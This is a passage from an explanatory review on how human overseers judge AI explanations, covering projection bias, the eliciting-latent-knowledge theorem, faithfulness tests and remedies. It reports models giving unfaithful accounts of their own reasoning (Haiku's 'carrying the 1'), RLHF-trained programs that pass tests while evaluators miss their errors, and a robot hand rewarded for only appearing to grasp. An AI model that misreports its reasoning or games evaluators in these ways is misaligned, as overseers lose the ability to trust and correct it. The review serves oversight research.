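Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of causes and effects, some of which the developers cannot observe. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody has measured sunshine. Feedback can depend only on what the developers observe, so they can't directly reward true answers about sunshine. Under the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to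 produce an honest model, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Training could still produce an honest model, but the theorem does not show how likely that is.

These arguments concern facts in the world, such as where a diamond is, but the problem they describe is harder to avoid when the question is how the model itself reached an answer. Asked how it added 36 and 59, a direct translator would describe the model's two parallel paths, while a human simulator would describe carrying the 1. An overseer who assumes that the model adds as people do would mark the simulator right and the translator wrong. Projection could therefore corrupt the label for even a simple sum, whereas in the vault example the overseers label easy cases reliably.

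An overseer can tell the two reporters apart only when the truth differs from what the overseer believes and the overseer has some way to learn the truth. The owner of a vault can eventually open it and look, but an overseer who relies on the model's account of its own reasoning has no comparable way to check. Each account that matches the overseer's expectation makes the simulator look more honest.

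Haiku could have learned to give its false account of its sum by imitating training text, without any influence from raters, so the account is not evidence that this has happened. A model could therefore give human-sounding explanations before anyone rates it, and it would keep giving them unless ratings discouraged them.

### Do raters reward reasoning like their own?

The weight of 2 in the illustration was invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. No published study appears to have recorded how raters would reason through a problem and then tested whether they favour explanations that use the same reasoning, though several come close.

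Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues (2024), in *Just Like Me*, interviewed 20 people about eight situations that might involve subtle sexism. Each situation came with an explanation of why it was or wasn't sexist, written by either a person or GPT-3, an early large language model. The interviewers did not ask for participants' own opinions, but 19 of the 20 compared the explanations with their opinions anyway, 97 times in total. Participants found explanations more convincing and trustworthy when they agreed with them. One remarked, "This feels like a response that I would have, personally", and took this as a sign that a human had written it. The study is small, and agreeing with someone's opinion is different from recognizing their way of reasoning, because people can reach the same opinion for different reasons.

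In a larger experiment, reported in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi varied how closely an AI's mistakes resembled human ones. With advice from a decision aid, 901 people estimated ages from photographs, predicted reoffending or predicted whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. The researchers built aids that were equally accurate but made mistakes on different cases: those most people get wrong, those most people get right, or random ones. People judged the aids with human-like errors to be more accurate, more useful and more predictable, and were more likely to take their advice when it contradicted their own first answer.

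The aids in that study gave no reasoning. Their errors resembled typical human errors, so the result fits anthropomorphic projection better than self-projection. The result may not involve projection at all, because an aid that fails where most people fail will agree with most people more often, and people may think well of a source that agrees with them.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people went along with an AI's predictions 90.7% of the time when its explanations fitted human intuitions about the task, and only 22% to 25% of the time in two conditions where they did not. The researchers expected people to share these intuitions, and agreeing with a prediction is different from preferring its explanation. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people how an AI's reasoning affected their trust. One participant looked for whether the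 AI "did or did not consider certain things that I was thinking about", which is close to self-projection but is only one person's remark.

The clearest measurements come from AI raters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had nine language models grade the answers of 39 others, and all nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The paper compares this to affinity bias, the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates with knowledge and traits like their own. Developers who replace human raters with models may be replacing one bias towards the familiar with another, but finding this bias in AI judges does not show that people have it when they read explanations.

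A direct test would control which reasoning is familiar to raters. Researchers could invent a type of puzzle with two equally good solution methods and teach each rater one at random. Raters would then compare pairs of correct explanations, one for each method, matched for length and fluency. If raters only favor whichever method is easier to explain, both groups should prefer it equally. If they reward resemblance to their own reasoning, each group should lean toward the method it learned. With the weights in the illustration, and the resemblance scores reversed for the second group, 77% of one group and 23% of the other would choose the first explanation. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of difference.

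Two additions would connect the result to oversight. The researchers could pair the explanations with a small model built to use one known method, so they know which explanation is faithful and can see whether raters reject it for being unfamiliar. They could also train a separate reward model on each group's choices, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. If the copies explained their solutions differently but still solved the puzzles in the same way, the raters' habits would have changed the explanations without changing the reasoning.

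### Why readable reasoning still helps

A preference for familiar reasoning is partly justified, because people can check a method they know more quickly and thoroughly, which makes real errors easier to find. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues wanted separate steps for this reason. One wanted to see "at what step the answer is going in the wrong direction".

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model tended to divide its programs into small named parts before RLHF, and evaluators could often find the faulty part of an incorrect program by reading it. After RLHF, its incorrect programs had fewer such parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to writing tests, which the programs often passed. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests but not for being readable. A rater who favoured code like their own might have prevented some of this harm.

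Errors also often develop in steps that a reader can follow. When Du and colleagues traced how their smallest model reached wrong answers with reasoning mode on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and jumped suddenly in 24%. With reasoning mode off, sudden jumps were more common than gradual rises. A gradual rise gives an overseer more than one chance to notice the problem, although Levy and colleagues found that readers are poor at identifying which step led to which.

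But this defence applies only to errors in the argument itself, and an explanation that describes carrying the 1 has no such errors. Familiar reasoning helps an overseer judge whether an argument is sound, but it can mislead them about whether the model used that argument.

Raters may not prefer the explanations that help them find errors. *Graphionale* (2026) compared written AI reasoning with the same kind of reasoning drawn as a graph. On verbal problems, the graphs made the AI's errors highly visible and brought people's reliance on the AI closer to what was warranted, but people rated them more demanding and less satisfying than the text. On visual puzzles, the graphs made people's judgments worse, but people rated them more engaging and helpful. A developer who trained on those ratings would have chosen the less useful format in both cases.

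## What reduces the error

Neither warning people about projection nor showing them the right figure after each estimate helped Krueger and Clement's students. Describing an AI as a black box worked better in Dreyfuss and Raux's small experiment. Other remedies change which explanation an overseer sees, how researchers test that explanation, the form of the text, the overseer's experience of the model, or what developers infer from the overseer's ratings.

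### Choosing explanations that correct the reader

If a reader expects the wrong output, an explainer can look for evidence that will change their mind. Bayesian Teaching does this with a "modelled reader", a program that stands in for the person. It scores many possible explanations by how strongly each would lead the modelled reader to the AI's real output, and favours those with high scores:

chance of choosing an explanation ∝ *P*(modelled reader infers the AI's label | picture, explanation)

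Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tested the method on an image classifier. In one trial, the picture shows a barn but the AI has labelled it "flagpole". An explanation consists of four training pictures, two of barns and two of flagpoles. The modelled reader compares how well the new picture fits each pair:

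*P*(infers "flagpole") = fit with flagpoles / (fit with flagpoles + fit with barns)

If the fit is 0.6 with the flagpoles and 0.1 with the barns, the score is about 0.86. A set of examples counted as helpful if its score was above 0.8.

They made saliency maps by the same logic, treating pixels as small examples. They covered parts of each picture with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the AI more confident in its label.

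In the experiment, 631 participants each predicted which of two labels the AI chose for each of 150 pictures. The AI had labelled 100 of the pictures wrongly. Fifteen versions of the task varied whether people saw category names, helpful or random examples, and maps. Nobody learned whether their predictions were right. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps.

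| Prediction match | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| AI wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| AI right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The explanations helped people predict the AI's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. As in the 2022 experiment with saliency maps, the overall benefit depends on how often the AI fails. With effects of this size, the explanations would improve people's predictions overall only if the AI was wrong on more than about 36% of pictures.

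Much of the improvement may have come from general doubt about the AI. People who saw explanations were less likely to predict the true label, whether the AI had chosen it or not. The drop in log-odds was almost the same in both cases (0.49 when the AI was wrong and 0.43 when it was right). People who had become more suspicious of the AI, without knowing which pictures it had got wrong, would have produced a similar pattern.

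Across all versions of the task, maps improved predictions when the AI was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Compared with random examples, helpful whole examples improved predictions when the AI was right but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that examples teach people about categories they don't know well, such as two similar breeds of terrier. A map is more useful to someone who already knows the categories and can see that the AI looked in the wrong place.

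They conclude that the explanations reduced projection. Without explanations, people were especially bad at predicting the AI's mistakes on familiar categories, and explanations weakened this pattern. But, as in the 2022 experiment, people may have been expecting the AI to be accurate rather than projecting, since they also know the right label more often when a category is familiar. The model of the reader used to choose the examples was also nearly a copy of the AI, and it didn't include a reader's own expectations about what the AI would do. A version that included each overseer's expectations might correct them better, but someone would have to measure those expectations first.

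### Testing explanations by prediction

Participants in that experiment predicted the AI's label for the same picture the explanation was about, but an overseer usually needs to know what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured the counterfactual simulatability of explanations, which is how well people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other, related inputs.

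In one example, someone asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say yes again if asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it said no. Although the explanation was coherent and accurate about Morocco, it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

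The main score, precision, covers only the questions for which readers think the explanation implies an answer:

precision = questions where the model answers as readers expected / questions where readers expected an answer

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for explanations by GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same answer, plausibility and precision correlated at only about 0.01 to 0.02. Noisy ratings can't fully account for this, since different raters' plausibility scores correlated at almost 0.4. Choosing the explanation that people found most plausible would therefore have barely improved their predictions.

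Readers also had to use their own knowledge where an explanation left gaps. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that pigs can too. A model that did not classify pigs as omnivores could answer no without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues would count this against the explanation, though the reader caused the error by assuming that the model classifies pigs as omnivores.

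Precision does not show how much an explanation helped, because readers might have guessed right without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared predictions with and without the explanation:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most of the related cases differed from the original in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that gave the same answer, so they must contain some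 information specific to that model.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit much less. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations barely improved people's predictions, but explanations from several models raised a strong AI judge's accuracy by about 15 points on average and a weaker judge's by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Tests with AI readers can show that an explanation contains useful information, but they don't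 show whether a human overseer will find it.

Some of that information is about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had an AI judge predict how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing a model's chain of thought on one question raised the share of exactly correct predictions on another by 18 to 24 points. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But a chain of thought from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that helps predict any of these models, such as whether the passage contains an answer.

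Making the explanations more fluent added little. A template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the model's answer improved the judge's predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another language model turned evidence chosen by the same method into smoother prose, the improvement was only about 2 points.

Chen and colleagues suggested training models to write explanations that score well on such tests, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes a similar approach. This training would reward explanations for leading to useful predictions rather than for winning approval. If AI judges do the scoring, however, models may learn to write explanations that help AI readers more than people.

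### Changing the form of the text

A long chain of thought can be hard to check because it mixes facts, assumptions and results. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its reasoning as separate steps, each with its own goal, premises and partial result. Readers could click on part of a step to see which earlier parts it relied on, or correct a step and have the model redo the rest.

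Of the 80 people in the analysis, 37 saw these structured steps and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought. Each person judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, and two of the solutions were wrong.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among people who noticed a mistake | 36% | 60% |

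The structured steps received better ratings but did not help people judge or correct solutions. People did worse at both tasks with structured steps, although the differences could be due to chance. Of the 37 people who saw structured steps, 13 noticed at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 others. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. The two groups also read different solutions, so the mistakes in one set may have been harder to find.

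A format that helps people find errors might not help them understand the model. A reader can catch a wrong multiplication by redoing it, without learning why the model got it wrong or whether it will do so again. They could find every error in a solution and still assume that the model works as they do. To measure understanding, Schröppel would have needed to ask participants to predict how the model would do on the next problem. Finding the error may be enough, however, when someone only has to approve a single answer.

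### Teaching overseers a model's habits

Overseers can also learn by watching what a model does. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested this with Vicki, a model that answered questions about pictures. Vicki's answers followed regular patterns. When asked about the colour of a small object, it often gave the main colour of the picture, and it answered questions about people even when the picture contained none.

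Each participant saw one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different pictures, and predicted Vicki's exact answer for each. Some participants saw Vicki's actual answer after each of the first 50 predictions. On the last 50 pictures, when nobody got feedback, this group was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for participants who had never received feedback. Always guessing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so the group had learned more than which answer Vicki gave most often.

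In a separate task, people predicted only whether Vicki would be right. Feedback raised their accuracy from about 63% to 76%. Adding explanations to the feedback, such as Vicki's confidence or a map of where it was looking, did not clearly improve predictions in either task. The researchers tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that may not have existed.

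Feedback probably worked here, after failing to reduce projection among Krueger and Clement's students, because people got feedback on the same question every time. A person who learns that Vicki answers "daytime" instead of giving a clock time can use that on the next picture, while learning how many adults like poetry is little help in estimating how many are hurt by criticism. But the experiment didn't measure projection, so people may have learned Vicki's habits and still relied on their own answers when those habits didn't help. The groups were also small, with at most two people per question in each condition.

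Current language models answer a much wider range of questions, and their failures follow less obvious patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people descriptions of the kinds of questions a language model gets wrong. Participants became better at anticipating the model's failures in 10 subjects of a standard multiple-choice test, but worse in 4. One difficulty was recognizing whether a new question fitted a description. For example, someone who knows that a model struggles with questions about exceptions to a rule still has to notice when a question involves an exception.

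Training may also go out of date when a developer replaces the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found informally that what people learned about one picture model carried over to another, but they still recommended that people refamiliarize themselves with the model after every major update.

### Modelling what the overseer believes

Developers could also account for the overseer's beliefs when interpreting ratings, without trying to change those beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so people rewarded it. If the developers had known that people believed they were seeing a grasp, they could have applied the reward to grasping rather than to stopping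 in front of the ball.

In Lang and Forré's theory, an overseer cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour. They rate the features they believe are present, but what they want depends on the features that really are:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value to the overseer)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value to the overseer)

For the two accounts of how Haiku added 36 and 59, the relevant features might be whether the account is clear and whether it describes what Haiku did. Suppose the overseer values clarity at 1 and truth at 3, but the developers don't know this.

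| Account | Clarity | Believed truth | Actual truth | Rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Two parallel paths | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

An ordinary reward model would learn to favour the explanation that describes carrying the 1. But developers who know what the overseer believes can work out the overseer's values from the ratings. The overseer gave the account of the two paths 0.5 for a clarity of 0.5 and believed it was false, so clarity must be worth 1. This leaves 3 for truth in the first rating. The developers can calculate that the overseer would prefer the account of the two paths if they knew it was true.

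This fails if the overseer always takes clarity as a sign of truth. They would then give the second account 0.5 for believed truth and rate it 2, half the rating of the first. Any two values that add up to 4 would fit both ratings, so the developers couldn't tell how much the overseer cares about truth. Lang and Forré call a model of the overseer "complete" if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true worth of the AI's behaviour.

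To use the method, developers must know which features the overseer cares about and what the overseer believes about each one. To reward the right account, they must also know which account is true, and usually nobody can see that. The theory also assumes that values add up in this simple way and that overseers can turn them into a score. The researchers show that developers can use a less exact model of the overseer if it is flexible enough to represent everything the exact one could, and they suggest building one from large general-purpose AI models. They have not tested this in an experiment.

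Measurements of projection, such as those by He and colleagues, could supply some of the missing beliefs. With a similar formula for reasoning, developers could predict when an overseer will mistake a familiar account for a true one, but they would first need measurements of how overseers project their own reasoning.

### A procedure for overseers

An overseer can combine some of these ideas to check their own assumptions. Suppose the prompt for a multiple-choice question mentions that a professor favours B, and the model answers B. Before reading the model's reasoning, the overseer solves the problem and writes down how. They then read the model's chain of thought, which gives much the same argument for B as their own and mentions the professor only in passing.

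The overseer's notes show which parts of the prompt their own reasoning did not use, and those are good parts to change. In this case, the overseer changes the prompt so that the professor favours C, writes down a prediction that the model will still answer B, and runs the new prompt. If the model now answers C, its answer depended on something the overseer would have ignored, even if its argument looked familiar.

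*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so the overseer should run both versions of the prompt several times and compare how often the model chooses B. Changing the prompt only requires being able to query the model again, but an overseer with more access could also remove steps from its chain of thought.

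The method with the best evidence is predicting a model's answer and then checking it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants learned the habits of Vicki this way, but Vicki was an old model that answered questions about images, and participants had no chain of thought to read. Researchers have used changed cases mainly to measure how good explanations are. Their studies show that people poorly predict a model's answers to such cases from explanations alone, which is a reason to run the model on the changed case instead of trusting the prediction.

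None of these experiments tested whether writing down one's own reasoning first reduces projection. Participants in He and colleagues' study chose before they predicted and still projected, so writing first may not weaken the tendency and could even strengthen it. Its main use is to leave a record that the model's text can't influence. After several cases, the overseer can use that record to check whether their wrong predictions lean towards what they would have done.

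The procedure is more useful for learning what an answer depends on than for learning how the model worked it out. To distinguish carrying the 1 from Haiku's use of two parallel paths, the overseer would need a sum on which the two methods give different answers, and someone who knows only the school method may not think of such a sum.
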